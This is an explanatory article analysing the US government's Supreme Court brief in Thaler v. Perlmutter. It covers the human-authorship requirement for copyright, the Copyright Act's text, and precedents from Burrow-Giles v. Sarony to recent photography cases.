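# The US Government's Supreme Court Brief on AI Authorship: Thaler v. Perlmutter

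## The image, the application and the law behind them

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a lawsuit over whether a picture made by an AI system, with no human author, can be copyrighted in the United States. Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who built the system, lost in two lower courts and petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case. On 23 January 2026, Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, filed the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, which asked the justices to refuse. Its central claim is that only a human being can be the "author" of a copyrightable work under the Copyright Act of 1976. The justices declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler.

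The government's argument was narrower than the news headlines, which said that AI-generated works cannot have copyright. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed anything creative to the picture, and he had named the machine as its author. The Department of Justice therefore treated the case as raising only the question of whether a machine can be an author, and set aside how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI tools. It added that the Office does not reject works merely because their authors used AI. Between March 2023 and January 2025, the Office registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material. Within days of the filing, IPWatchdog also noted the argument's narrow scope in *DOJ Urges Supreme Court to Deny Cert in Thaler's Latest Bid*.

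### Authors, works and registration

American copyright law is based on a clause in Article I of the Constitution that lets Congress promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving authors and inventors exclusive rights in their writings and discoveries for a limited time. The clause creates no copyright by itself, and Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court's opinion in the case, noted that federal copyright reaches only as far as Congress extends it by statute. Congress passed the first such statute in 1790, for the benefit of the "author or authors" of certain works. The reasoning is economic, since a book or a print can be expensive to make and cheap to copy. Congress grants its author a temporary monopoly as a means of encouraging people to keep making such works.

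Under section 102(a) of the current Act, copyright exists "in original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression." A work is original if its author made it without copying and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The Supreme Court set that low bar in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* in 1991. A work is fixed once the author, or someone acting with the author's authority, has put it into a lasting form such as a canvas or a computer file. It must also be a work of authorship, but Congress defined neither that phrase nor the word "author." According to the House report on the 1976 bill, which the Copyright Office quoted when it turned Thaler down, Congress left the phrase undefined on purpose, to carry over the standard of originality that courts had worked out under the Copyright Act of 1909.

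Copyright belongs at first to the author, who has the exclusive right to copy the work and to make new works based on it, generally for life plus 70 years. If an employee makes a work as part of the job, or a freelancer makes one under certain written commissions, it is a work made for hire, and the law "considers" the employer or client to be the author. Thaler claimed that his picture was a work made for hire.

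Copyright protects expression, the particular form that someone gives to an idea, and not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a flooded cathedral, but needs permission to copy another painter's picture of one. This distinction also helps to identify the author. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 dispute over a sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as, in general, the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The Department of Justice relied on that description in its brief. On this view, someone who thinks of a picture and leaves all the rest to somebody else is not its author.

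Copyright attaches as soon as someone fixes a qualifying work. Registration, which is the Copyright Office's acceptance of a claim, is not a condition of copyright, but the owner of a US work generally cannot sue an infringer until the Office has registered the work or refused to, and some monetary remedies depend on registering early. Howell (2023), in *Memorandum Opinion*, the trial court's ruling against Thaler, explained that a certificate of registration confirms a copyright that already existed, and that a work the Office correctly refuses because it is not copyrightable subject matter never had copyright. The dispute over Thaler's application therefore also decided whether the picture had copyright.

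The Register of Copyrights heads the Copyright Office, a department of the Library of Congress. The Office's staff check whether a work is copyrightable and whether the application meets the Act's other requirements. They generally accept the facts that an applicant states, so Thaler's account of his picture carried great weight. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the registration staff to reconsider. A second request goes to the Review Board, which makes the Office's final decision. The Board consists of the Register, the Office's General Counsel (either may send a deputy) and a third member whom the Register appoints. The applicant can then challenge the decision in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which courts review federal agency decisions.

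Thaler's case is about whether something new made by a machine can have a copyright of its own. Whether a company may copy books, songs or photographs to train a model is a separate question about other people's existing copyrights, usually argued in terms of infringement and fair use. Answering one does not settle the other, since a picture from a system whose developer licensed every training image could still lack an author. Howell mentioned training only in a list of questions for later cases, one of which was how to judge the originality of AI output when the system may have learned from unknown earlier works.

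### A machine on the author line

Thaler is president and chief executive of Imagination Engines, according to Holland & Knight's *Questions Surround AI-Generated Art and Copyright Authorship* (2022). He invented an AI system that he calls the Creativity Machine. In 2012, well before text-prompted image generators were common, the system produced a picture of railway tracks running toward an archway amid green and purple plants. Thaler titled it "A Recent Entrance to Paradise." According to his application, it was first published on 25 May 2016.

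Thaler applied to register the image on 3 November 2018, though some sources say 2019. The 2018 date is the application date on the form, which is part of the Copyright Office's file on the application. The government placed that file before the trial court with the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022). Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, certified the form on the same day, and Thaler's complaint gives the same date. Crouch, in *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works*, also has 2018. Millett wrote that Thaler applied on 19 May 2019, and Sterne Kessler also places the application in 2019. The later year seems to come from another box on the form, headed "Registration Decision Date," which reads 19 May 2019. It is unclear why the box has that date, since the file contains no decision from that day and the first refusal came almost three months later.

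The entries that shaped the case were these:

| Field on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Creativity Machine |
| Author created | 2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine |
| Work made for hire | Yes |
| Domiciled in | United States |
| Copyright claimant | Steven Thaler (a misspelling of Stephen) |
| Transfer statement | Ownership of the machine |

In a note to the Office, Thaler repeated that an algorithm had created the artwork autonomously and asked to register it as a work made for hire, with the copyright going to him as the machine's owner. He claimed to own the copyright but not to have made the picture. The form also listed a home country for the machine. Millett later cited machines' lack of a domicile as one sign that authors under the Act are human.

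Crouch, a law professor who writes about intellectual property, calls the matter a test case that Thaler and Abbott set up. The correspondence supports this: Abbott told the Office that it knew of the machine's role only because the applicant had disclosed it, and that anyone controlling such a system could have registered the output under their own name. Naming the machine as the author isolated the question of machine authorship, but it also meant giving up from the start the more ordinary claim that Thaler was the author and the Creativity Machine his tool.

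### Three refusals at the Copyright Office

An examiner refused the application on 12 August 2019 for lack of human authorship, citing the form's statement that a machine had created the work autonomously.

In his first request for reconsideration, signed on 23 September 2019, Abbott agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" and that an AI had generated it autonomously. But he argued that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute or the case law. He wanted the Office to recognize the AI as the author and the AI's owner as the copyright owner, since a machine cannot hold property. Much of the letter was about policy. Abbott wrote that although machines do not respond to financial incentives, the people who build and own them do, so copyright in the output would make creative AI more valuable and lead to more works. He also argued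 that refusing copyright would tempt people to pass off a machine's work as their own.

In that letter, Abbott mentioned that Thaler was the AI's user and programmer as well as its owner, but only to show that Thaler should own any copyright in a work whose author was a machine. That detail looks more important now than it probably did then. Another applicant might have based the whole claim on it, arguing that a person who programs and runs a system is the author of what it makes.

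The Office refused again on 30 March 2020 because it had seen no evidence of sufficient creative input or intervention by a human. Abbott's second request, dated 27 May 2020, made the same arguments in largely the same words.

The Review Board gave the final refusal on 14 February 2022. Thaler's law firm, Brown Neri Smith & Khan, reproduced the decision in full in its *Appellant's Appendix* (2024). The Board accepted Thaler's statement that no person had contributed creatively. He could therefore win only by producing evidence of a human author or by persuading the Board to depart from what it called a century of copyright jurisprudence, and the Board found that he had done neither. It answered his constitutional argument by saying that Congress need not protect everything the Constitution would allow it to protect, and that an agency has to apply the statute Congress wrote. It also rejected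 the claim that the picture was a work made for hire, because such a work arises from an employment agreement or a written commission, and the Creativity Machine cannot enter into a contract.

The Board acknowledged that it knew of no American court that had decided whether an AI system can be an author, so it reasoned from cases about other nonhuman creators. It also declined to say how much human involvement would make a machine-generated work eligible for copyright, because Thaler had not claimed any human involvement.

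The Board's answer on dishonesty is the weakest part of its decision. The Board pointed out that a knowingly false statement in an application is a crime and that the Register can cancel an invalid registration. These measures deter applicants only if someone can detect the false statement. In his complaint, in the same Brown Neri Smith & Khan appendix, Thaler alleges that the Office has no means of testing whether a work came from an AI and that other applicants have very likely registered such works without saying so. He gives no examples, but the practical difficulty is clear. It affects how well the Office can enforce the rule but has little to do with what the word "author" means.

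### Judge Howell's ruling and the appeal

Thaler sued the Copyright Office and its Register, Shira Perlmutter, on 2 June 2022 in the federal district court in Washington. In a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge usually doesn't hold a trial, but reviews the file the agency had and decides whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or contrary to law. Both sides moved for summary judgment, a ruling on the law without a trial, and on 18 August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the government.

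Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright." The Copyright Act protects works of authorship, so a work must have an author, and dictionaries define an author as the source or creator of an intellectual or artistic work. Howell concluded, mainly from history, that this source must be human. The founders saw copyright as a way to encourage people to create. The 1909 Act allowed a "person" to secure copyright, and Congress kept the earlier standard of authorship when it rewrote the law in 1976. Courts had accepted photographs and other new media because a person's creative choices lay behind the image, but Thaler could not cite a court that had recognized copyright in a work of nonhuman origin.

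Some of Howell's arguments are stronger than others. A dictionary definition of "author" as a creator does not by itself exclude a machine, and Crouch observes that nothing in the statute explicitly requires a human author. The word "person" in the 1909 Act is not decisive either. Thaler's complaint pointed out that the law has treated corporations as authors for more than a century, and a corporation is a legal person without being human. Howell also reasoned that nonhuman actors need no incentive to create. That is true of the Creativity Machine, but it does not answer Abbott's point that the machine's owner might need one. The ruling leaves open how copyright might best encourage creative work involving AI. The unbroken line of cases was a stronger reason for a trial judge to rule as she did.

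Thaler had also offered several theories about how the copyright might have passed to him, including work made for hire and the ordinary rule that people own what their property produces. Howell thought these theories were premature. They explain who would own a copyright in the picture, which matters only if a copyright arose in the first place.

In court, Thaler changed his account of the facts, saying that he had given the AI instructions, controlled it entirely and had it operate only at his direction. Had he told the Copyright Office this in 2018, the case might have been about how much direction makes someone an author. Howell held that the new account came too late, because a court reviewing an agency's decision under the APA looks at the facts the agency had, and Thaler had twice confirmed to the Office that the AI generated the work autonomously. She described this human involvement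 as entirely absent from the record, which is a slight overstatement, since Abbott had mentioned in a letter that Thaler was the system's user and programmer. But the same letter expressly conceded the lack of human authorship, and Thaler had never withdrawn that concession.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed the district court's decision on 18 March 2025. Writing for a panel of three judges, Millett held that the Copyright Act, read as a whole, requires a human being to have authored a work "in the first instance." Because the statute was enough to decide the case, the panel did not rule on the Copyright Office's argument that the Constitution also requires a human author. The panel also did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. Howell had found that he gave up that argument before the Office, and the panel held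 that the single sentence disputing this finding in his opening brief on appeal was too little to preserve the point. Thaler asked the full court to rehear the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) of 12 May denied the request, and no judge had asked for a vote on it.

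## What the Copyright Act's text says about who can be an author

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the Department of Justice had to work out the word's meaning from the rest of the Act. It began with six provisions where it argued the word clearly refers to a human, not a machine. The government took all six from Millett's opinion for the D.C. Circuit, quoted a few of her words about each, and added almost no reasoning of its own. Crouch, in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called the approach "notably restrained" because it kept to statutory interpretation and stayed out of the policy debate over innovation.

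### Reading an undefined word in context

When Congress has not defined a word, courts start from its ordinary meaning, but that alone would not have decided this case. Thaler cited a 2023 Merriam-Webster entry that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something," and a machine that makes pictures arguably does that. Millett replied that a helpful dictionary entry is not enough. Courts also read a word in light of the whole statute and presume that it has the same meaning throughout.

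A judge looks at each place Congress used the word and asks what kind of thing would make sense in all of them. A hotel's rules might never define "guest," but if they require guests to show a passport and let guests' children eat free, a reader will conclude that a guest is a person and not a pet, even though many guests have no children.

Both sides accepted this method. The Department of Justice cited *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, for it. Millett relied on an older case, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, relied on the same case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the October 2025 filing that asked the justices to hear Thaler's case. The two sides disagreed about which provisions matter and how much. The Copyright Office's view of the text did not bind Millett, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must decide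 for themselves what a statute means.

### The six provisions

| Section | What Congress wrote | What the government inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 201(a) | Copyright "vests initially in the author or authors of the work" | A machine cannot own property, so it cannot be an author |
| 302(a) | Copyright lasts for "the life of the author and 70 years after the author's death" | A machine has no life |
| 203(a)(2) | A dead author's right to cancel a transfer goes to the "widow or widower," children or grandchildren | A machine has no spouse or heirs |
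| 204(a) | A transfer needs a document "signed by the owner of the rights conveyed" | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one |
| 104(a) | Unpublished works have protection "without regard to the nationality or domicile of the author" | A machine has no nationality or domicile |
| 101 | Joint authors work "with the intention that their contributions be merged" | A machine intends nothing |

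Section 201(a) is the strongest of these. Copyright vests in the author the moment the work exists, so an author that cannot own property cannot receive it. Abbott had himself told the Copyright Office that a machine cannot hold property, which is why Thaler claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. But section 201(a) gives the copyright to the author and does not mention the author's owner. This is a good argument against machine authorship, but it does not show that authors must be human, because a corporation can own property too. It would also fail if a legislature ever gave AI systems the capacity to own property.

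Section 204(a), which covers transfers of copyright ownership, adds little to this. The government wrote in its brief that the owner must sign, but the full text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, also accepts the signature of the owner's "duly authorized agent" and exempts transfers by operation of law. Corporations routinely sell copyrights through agents. A machine cannot appoint an agent because it has no legal capacity, which is also why it cannot own property. The section is also about owners, and an author who never sells a copyright does not have to sign anything.

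The life-plus-70 term in section 302(a) is better evidence, though it is only the general rule. It applies "except as provided by the following subsections." One of those, 302(c), sets a fixed term of 95 years from first publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, for anonymous works, pseudonymous works and works made for hire. Some copyright terms therefore don't depend on anyone's life, as Abbott pointed out in the petition.

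Millett answered that even the fixed terms roughly match a human lifespan. The House report on the 1976 bill supports her. According to the extract in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the fixed terms were then 75 and 100 years, and the committee expected them to average out at about the ordinary term of the author's life plus 50 years. The committee wanted fixed terms for works whose authorship was secret and for those where "the 'author' is not an individual." The committee itself put "author" in quotation marks, which suggests that it regarded a company as an author only in a special sense.

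These rules would fit a machine's work badly. Unless the work counted as anonymous or made for hire, its copyright would last for the machine's life plus 70 years. A machine is not alive, so that term would have no end, but the Constitution allows copyright only for limited times. Section 302(e) might supply a limit, but a court would have to pretend that the machine had died. That section lets people presume, after 95 or 120 years, that an author is long dead if the Copyright Office's records contain nothing to the contrary.

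Section 203 lets an author cancel a transfer or license, generally after 35 years, and passes that right to the author's family at death. This is weak evidence that every author must be capable of having a family, since many people die without a spouse or children. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress provided for them in 1998 by adding a subparagraph that gives the right to the author's executor or another representative. The wording still suggests that an author is a person, because it refers to the author's death and Congress defined the author's "widow" or "widower" by the law of the place where the author was living.

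The right to cancel does not apply to works made for hire. Abbott saw this as a sign that Congress had made room for nonhuman authors, because a corporation or an AI has no family to protect. The exemption fits the government's reading at least as well, because Congress exempted the works whose legal author may be a company and assumed that the author of any other work could have a surviving spouse.

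Section 104(a) is the weakest of the six. It protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile (permanent legal home). The House report, in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, describes it as imposing no such qualifications. Because the provision makes these attributes irrelevant, it is poor evidence that every author has them. It also did not apply to Thaler's picture, since it covers only unpublished works and the picture, by his own account, first appeared in 2016.

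The government could have chosen section 104(b), on published works, where an author's nationality or domicile can decide whether a work is protected. But that text also has difficulties, because the list of qualifying authors in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* includes stateless persons, who have no nationality, and the "sovereign authority" of a treaty country, which is not a human being.

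The definition of a joint work is different because it concerns an author's state of mind. Two people who write a song together are joint authors only if they intend to combine their contributions. A novelist working alone needs no such intention, so the definition covers only some authors. The inference also depends on Millett's statement that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything," for which she gave no argument. A judge can look up whether the law allows a machine to own property, but whether a machine can have intentions is partly a factual question and partly a philosophical one, and the answer may differ from one machine to another.

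The Department of Justice also misquoted this definition in its brief, writing that joint authors intend their contributions to merge into "separable or independent parts of a unitary whole." The official text of section 101, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, reads "inseparable or interdependent." Millett had the correct wording in the passage the government cited.

The mistake nearly reverses the meaning. A song's words and music are interdependent, and two people's contributions to a novel they rewrite together may be inseparable. Congress put independent contributions in a different category, the collective work, such as an encyclopedia or a magazine. The mistake does not affect the government's argument, which depends on the word "intention," and the brief quotes that word correctly. It would matter in a dispute over whether two contributors had made a joint work, because a lawyer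 who copied the definition from the brief would misstate the test.

### Machines as tools

Millett made a seventh point, which the government mentioned in its account of her ruling but left off its own list. She wrote that whenever Congress referred to machines in the Act, it treated them as tools. It defined a computer program as a set of instructions for use in a computer to bring about a result. It assumed that a machine has an owner who can have it serviced or repaired. It gave "machine" the same definition as "device" and "process."

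Most of these passages are about machines that copy, store or play existing works. The definition of "copies," for example, covers objects from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine or device." Congress had no reason to consider who would be the author of machine-generated work when it wrote about projectors and computer repairs, so these passages are weak evidence that a machine could never be an author.

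The definition shared by "device," "machine" and "process" is more useful to the government. The Act defines each as "one now known or later developed," so Congress had future machines in mind and still grouped them with devices and processes. It used no similar phrase to extend the word "author" to new kinds of creator.

### Authors without heirs or property

Human authors often lack some of the attributes on the government's list. Millett addressed this objection by writing that the court was not treating any single provision as a necessary condition of authorship. An author does not need children, a domicile or a conventional signature.

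Even the ability to own property has not always been necessary for authorship. Under the nineteenth-century doctrine of coverture, married women could not own property, including copyrights, but copyright still protected the books they wrote. Millett gave the example of a Mrs. Terhune, a married woman whom the Supreme Court recognized in 1892 as the author of a book.

This concession is in some tension with Millett's reading of section 201(a), three pages earlier, that an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute. Limiting that earlier passage to the present Act would reconcile the two, since Mrs. Terhune wrote under older laws. But if no provision is decisive alone, section 201(a) cannot settle the question by itself.

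The Department of Justice quoted the flat statement about property but left out the concession, so its list looks like six separate disqualifications, most of which can be rebutted with the example of a childless or stateless novelist. Millett's version is harder to attack because she relied on all the provisions together. Mrs. Terhune could not own her copyright, but she had a life, a home and intentions, whereas the Creativity Machine, on Millett's account, has none of the attributes that the Act's provisions assume. Millett concluded that the best reading of the Act as a whole requires an author to be human.

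The six provisions give her only about three independent reasons. A machine cannot own property, sign a transfer or have a nationality because it is not a legal person. It has no lifespan, widow or children because it is not alive. The third reason is the claim that a machine has no intentions.

Millett also tried replacing "author" with "machine" in the text, which makes the statute refer to a machine's widow, children and nationality. The test is a little unfair to Thaler, who claimed only that "author" can include a machine, not that the two words mean the same thing. It would also rule out companies, which have long counted as authors, because substituting "corporation" gives equally strange results. Millett answered that a company is an author only because the law "considers" it one when it hires the person who made the work.

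### Thaler's replies

Abbott's simplest reply, made in the petition, was that section 102(a) protects original works of authorship without any "human restriction or requirement." He contrasted this with section 102(b), where Congress expressly denied protection to ideas, procedures, systems and several other things. Because Congress knew how to write an exclusion and wrote none for nonhuman creators, he concluded that it had chosen not to exclude them.

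But Abbott assumed what he had to prove. If "author" already meant a person, Congress had no need to add "human." The purpose of Section 102(b) is to keep an author from monopolizing the ideas in a work, and it leaves open who can be an author. The drafting history does not help him either. In the report reprinted in the U.S. Code, the House committee explained why it had left "original works of authorship" undefined. It ruled out any test of a work's novelty, ingenuity or artistic merit, but in that explanation it did not discuss whether the author had to be human.

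The Department of Justice did not answer the point about section 102(b). It replied that Thaler had failed to engage with the appeals court's analysis, then moved on to work made for hire. This criticism was mostly fair, because the petition discussed duration and termination mainly to show that Congress had provided for corporate authors. Abbott addressed the six provisions more directly in the *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* of 9 February 2026, and also relied on two definitions in section 101.

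The Act defines a work as anonymous if "no natural person is identified as author" on its copies or phonorecords (discs, tapes or other objects that hold recorded sound). Abbott argued that if Congress had meant only people who hide their names, it could have written of a "natural person author" who provides no name. He took the broader words it chose to include nonhuman authors. In *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight*, Crouch asked why, if every author must be a natural person, Congress needed a category for works on which no natural person is identified.

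When Abbott quoted the definition, he replaced the words "on the copies or phonorecords" with an ellipsis. Those words show that Congress was describing what appears on a title page or a record sleeve. A novel that a living writer publishes without their name on it fits the definition. The House report, in the U.S. Code, confirms that whether a work is anonymous depends on what the copies reveal. It also explains that if someone later reveals the author's identity in the Copyright Office's records, a term based on that author's life replaces the fixed term. Congress could write such a rule only because it expected most anonymous works to have a human author.

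The definition does give Abbott some support, because the adjective "natural" would be unnecessary if every author whom a copy could name were a human being. But the word is probably there because of works made for hire. A training manual, for example, may name only the company that employed its writers, and that company is legally the author.

Read literally, the definition also covers a print that credits only the Creativity Machine. The resulting fixed term would solve the problem of the machine's lifespan, but it would not give the picture a copyright, because the term applies only to an original work of authorship. Whether the picture is such a work was the issue in the case.

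Abbott's better example is the definition of a "United States work," the category of works that must be registered before a copyright owner can sue. Congress referred there to works of which "all the authors are legal entities with headquarters in the United States," without saying that the law "considers" these entities authors. This is a counterexample to Millett's claim, which the Department of Justice repeated in its brief, that Congress was careful not to use "author" by itself for nonhuman entities. Section 201(e), on government seizure of copyrights, also suggests that not all authors are individuals, because Congress wrote "individual author" there, and "individual" would otherwise be redundant.

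Abbott had shortened this quotation as well. In the U.S. Code, the words about legal entities apply only to audiovisual works, such as films. A studio is usually the author of a film because the people who made it were working for hire, and Congress made the employer the author "for purposes of this title," a title that includes the definitions. The passage shows that "author" can refer to a company, but not that it can refer to a machine, which is not a legal entity and has no headquarters.

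### Whether an assumption about people is a condition

Abbott's more general reply was that the government had mistaken an assumption for a rule. He wrote that many authors have been natural persons, so it is "unremarkable" that parts of the Act fit them. He has a point. Suppose an old law grants a pension to an officer's widow, because all officers were men when the legislature passed it. A court might well let a female officer's widower claim the pension, because the drafters assumed that officers would be men but did not require it.

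The comparison fails because a court changes only one word to cover the widower, but to cover a machine author it would have to decide who owns the copyright at the start, when the copyright ends and who can sell it. The ordinary rules on all of these assume that the author is a person.

When Congress wanted a company to take the author's place, it answered those questions in the Act. The employer owns the copyright from the beginning, the term is fixed, and no author or heir can cancel a transfer decades later. Congress wrote no such rules for machines. This is better evidence for the government than the provisions on widows and signatures. Abbott's own examples also support the government, since the fixed terms and the exemption from termination are part of the special treatment Congress gave employers. The lack of rules for machines also helps explain why Thaler wanted his picture to be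 a work made for hire, because the rules for such works would have answered most of the questions the Act leaves open for machines.

Even so, the government's reading is not the only possible one, and Millett claimed only that it was the best. The text supports the outcome of the case more firmly than it supports the Department of Justice's broader statement that only a human being can be an author. A machine has no life and no legal personality, so it fits the Act's ordinary rules very poorly. To show that the Act excludes every other nonhuman too, the government also had to account for the companies and public bodies that the law treats as authors. It did so mainly by relying on the word "considered."

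## Court precedent and Copyright Office practice since 1884

Besides relying on the Copyright Act's wording, the Department of Justice argued that "author" already meant a human creator when Congress passed the Act in 1976. It cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision about a photograph and two Copyright Office documents from the decade before the Act. Abbott used the same 1884 decision to argue the opposite.

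### Oscar Wilde, No. 18

In early 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a series of pictures of Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied photograph number 18, and Sarony sued. He won $600 for the printing plates and 85,000 copies, plus $10 for copies found in the company's possession. The best-known copies are advertising cards for the department store Ehrich Bros., according to Oscar Wilde in America, a website about Wilde's visits. Burrow-Giles made 30,000 of those, but Sarony used a different card in court.

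The company appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* in March 1884. The copyright statute already listed photographs, so the company argued instead that Congress had no power to protect them, because the Constitution mentions only the "writings" of "authors." It said that a camera merely transfers the outlines of an existing object to a plate. Someone who improved the chemicals or the machinery might deserve a patent, the company argued, but the rest of the process left no room for originality.

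Justice Samuel Miller began his answer with the word "writings." The first Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790, and a later one added prints in 1802. Many of the men who passed those laws had helped write the Constitution, so they presumably knew that the word covered more than text. He thought the 1802 law probably omitted photographs because photography did not exist yet. He used a dictionary to define "author" as "he to whom anything owes its origin," and concluded that Congress could protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author."

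Whether Sarony's photograph met that condition depended on the facts. The trial court had found that Sarony posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted, all from his own mental conception. Miller held that these findings made the picture an original work of art and Sarony its author. He left open whether ordinary photographs would qualify, writing that the company's description might be true of them and that "we decide nothing" on that question.

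Miller found support in *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English appeal from the year before. The owners of a London photography business had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team, then registered themselves as the picture's authors. The English judges held that the employee was the author. One of them, Lord Justice Cotton, described an author as the "inventive or mastermind" who originates or makes the thing. Abbott quoted this definition in his petition, but the case is an awkward one for a client who claimed a picture because he owned the machine that made it. The London proprietors owned the business and had arranged the job, and neither fact made them authors. (An American employer today would have the benefit of the rules on works made for hire.)

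### What each side took from the photograph

The Department of Justice relied on the words "original intellectual conceptions of the author." Sarony's photograph had copyright because it expressed his conception, so a picture that expresses nobody's conception lacks the quality that persuaded the Court. This is a fair inference, but the Court did not have to decide it, because nobody had proposed the camera as the author. The dispute was over whether Sarony's own contribution was enough. Justice Miller was also interpreting the Constitution, while Judge Millett had decided Thaler's case on the statute alone, so the government offered *Sarony* as evidence of what "author" ordinarily means in copyright law.

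Both sides quoted the losing company's argument as if the Court had accepted it. The government wrote that the Court had contrasted original art with the "merely mechanical" use of a device. Those words come from Miller's summary of the company's argument, and he decided nothing on that point. In the reply brief, Abbott wrote that the Court had allowed copyright even though a photograph "is the mere mechanical reproduction" of an object's features. That phrase comes from the same summary, and Miller upheld Sarony's copyright because the evidence showed that his picture was more than a mechanical reproduction.

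In his 2019 letter to the Copyright Office, Abbott argued that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle whether computer-generated works are copyrightable. But by 2025 he was presenting *Sarony*, a case from that era, as a model. He called the decision, which expanded "writing" to include photography, the last "watershed moment" for technology and copyright, and asked the Court for an equally important one on AI.

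The comparison leaves out that Congress had put photographs in the statute before Sarony sued, and that the Court upheld that choice. Thaler wanted the justices to extend the law to a new kind of author without any such instruction from Congress. Abbott's own petition quotes a 1976 House report explaining that Congress thought legislation necessary to give photographs, sound recordings and films full recognition. In the opinion attached to the petition, Millett likewise wrote that copyright had grown to cover new technologies at Congress's direction, not because courts gave settled words new meanings. Abbott and Millett both cited the 1968 decision *Fortnightly v. United Artists*. Abbott quoted its call to read old statutes in light of "drastic technological change," and Millett quoted its conclusion that accommodating new technology "is for Congress."

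In *Dr. Thaler Asks SCOTUS to Decide the GAI Authorship Question*, published by The Illusion of More, one critic accepted the "watershed" description but warned courts against relying too heavily on cases about technologies not comparable to generative AI. That objection would also weaken the government's use of *Sarony*, because a camera records a scene the photographer can see and arrange, and Miller had no reason to consider a machine that composes the scene itself.

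### A garden and a celestial book

The government cited more recent cases that mention human authorship directly. It wrote that appeals courts had "repeatedly rejected efforts to obtain copyright in works allegedly authored by nonhumans," and gave two examples.

The artist Chapman Kelley sued the Chicago Park District after it cut back a large wildflower garden he had planted in a city park. His claim depended on the garden being copyrightable. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a living garden is neither authored nor fixed in the way copyright requires, because natural forces determine how the plants look and the plants keep changing. Quoting a treatise by William Patry, the court wrote that "authorship is an entirely human endeavor."

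Millett described the Seventh Circuit as having "squarely held" that authors must be human, which is a little too strong. The court's statement that authors must be human helped explain why the plants' growth did not count as Kelley's authorship. But the lack of fixation was enough to defeat his claim, and Kelley was a human claiming to be the author, so the court could have ruled against him without deciding whether a nonhuman could be an author.

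*Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book whose words both sides believed came from celestial beings. The foundation, which claimed the copyright, sued Kristen Maaherra for distributing copies, and she argued that a book written by celestial beings could not be copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit agreed that "some element of human creativity must have occurred," but found that element in the work of the people who had questioned the beings and arranged the answers, so the foundation kept its copyright.

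The government cited *Urantia* as a case that rejected copyright for works by celestial beings. The court did reject that theory, but the brief does not mention that the copyright owner won. The judges found a human contribution, so they never had to refuse copyright for lack of one. Millett described *Urantia* more carefully than *Kelley*, writing that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" the human-authorship requirement.

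She also cited *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the suit over a monkey's photographs of itself, for the point that an animal cannot be an author. The government's brief does not cite it. The Ninth Circuit decided that case on the ground that the Copyright Act does not let animals sue, so it too did not rule directly on authorship. The appellate cases all favor the government's position, but before Millett's opinion, no appeals court had considered an application that named a machine as the only author.

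### Lucky photographs

Abbott's most practical argument was that a human-only rule would end copyright in photographs if the Copyright Office applied it consistently. This warning became the headline of IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025). Under its current manual, the Office will not register the output of a machine that "operates randomly or automatically" without creative input from a human author. Abbott replied that accidents are common in art and that courts have protected the results. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), the Second Circuit wrote that someone copying a painting might vary from it because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder, and could adopt the variation and copyright it.

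He then cited four decisions about photographs, and the Department of Justice answered each of them:

| Case | Abbott's point | The government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (Ninth Circuit, 2000) | Even a simple photograph shows its maker's personal influence | The photographer had made decisions about lighting, shading, angle and background |
| *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (New York trial court, 2005) | Being in the right place at the right time can make a picture original | The court was describing what "a person" may create |
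| *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (First Circuit, 2013) | The court did not deny copyright because of luck | Nobody disputed that the photographer had produced an original, expressive work |
| *Cruz v. Cox Media Group* (New York trial court, 2020) | An amateur's picture of a terrorism suspect's arrest qualified | The court found enough creativity in the photograph |

The government replied that nobody in any of these cases had tried to register a picture with the camera as its sole author. That is enough to distinguish them from Thaler's application. In each case a person had taken the picture, and where originality was in dispute, the judges could identify a choice that person had made. In *Cruz* the choice was the timing, since the photographer had noticed a "big commotion" before taking the picture.

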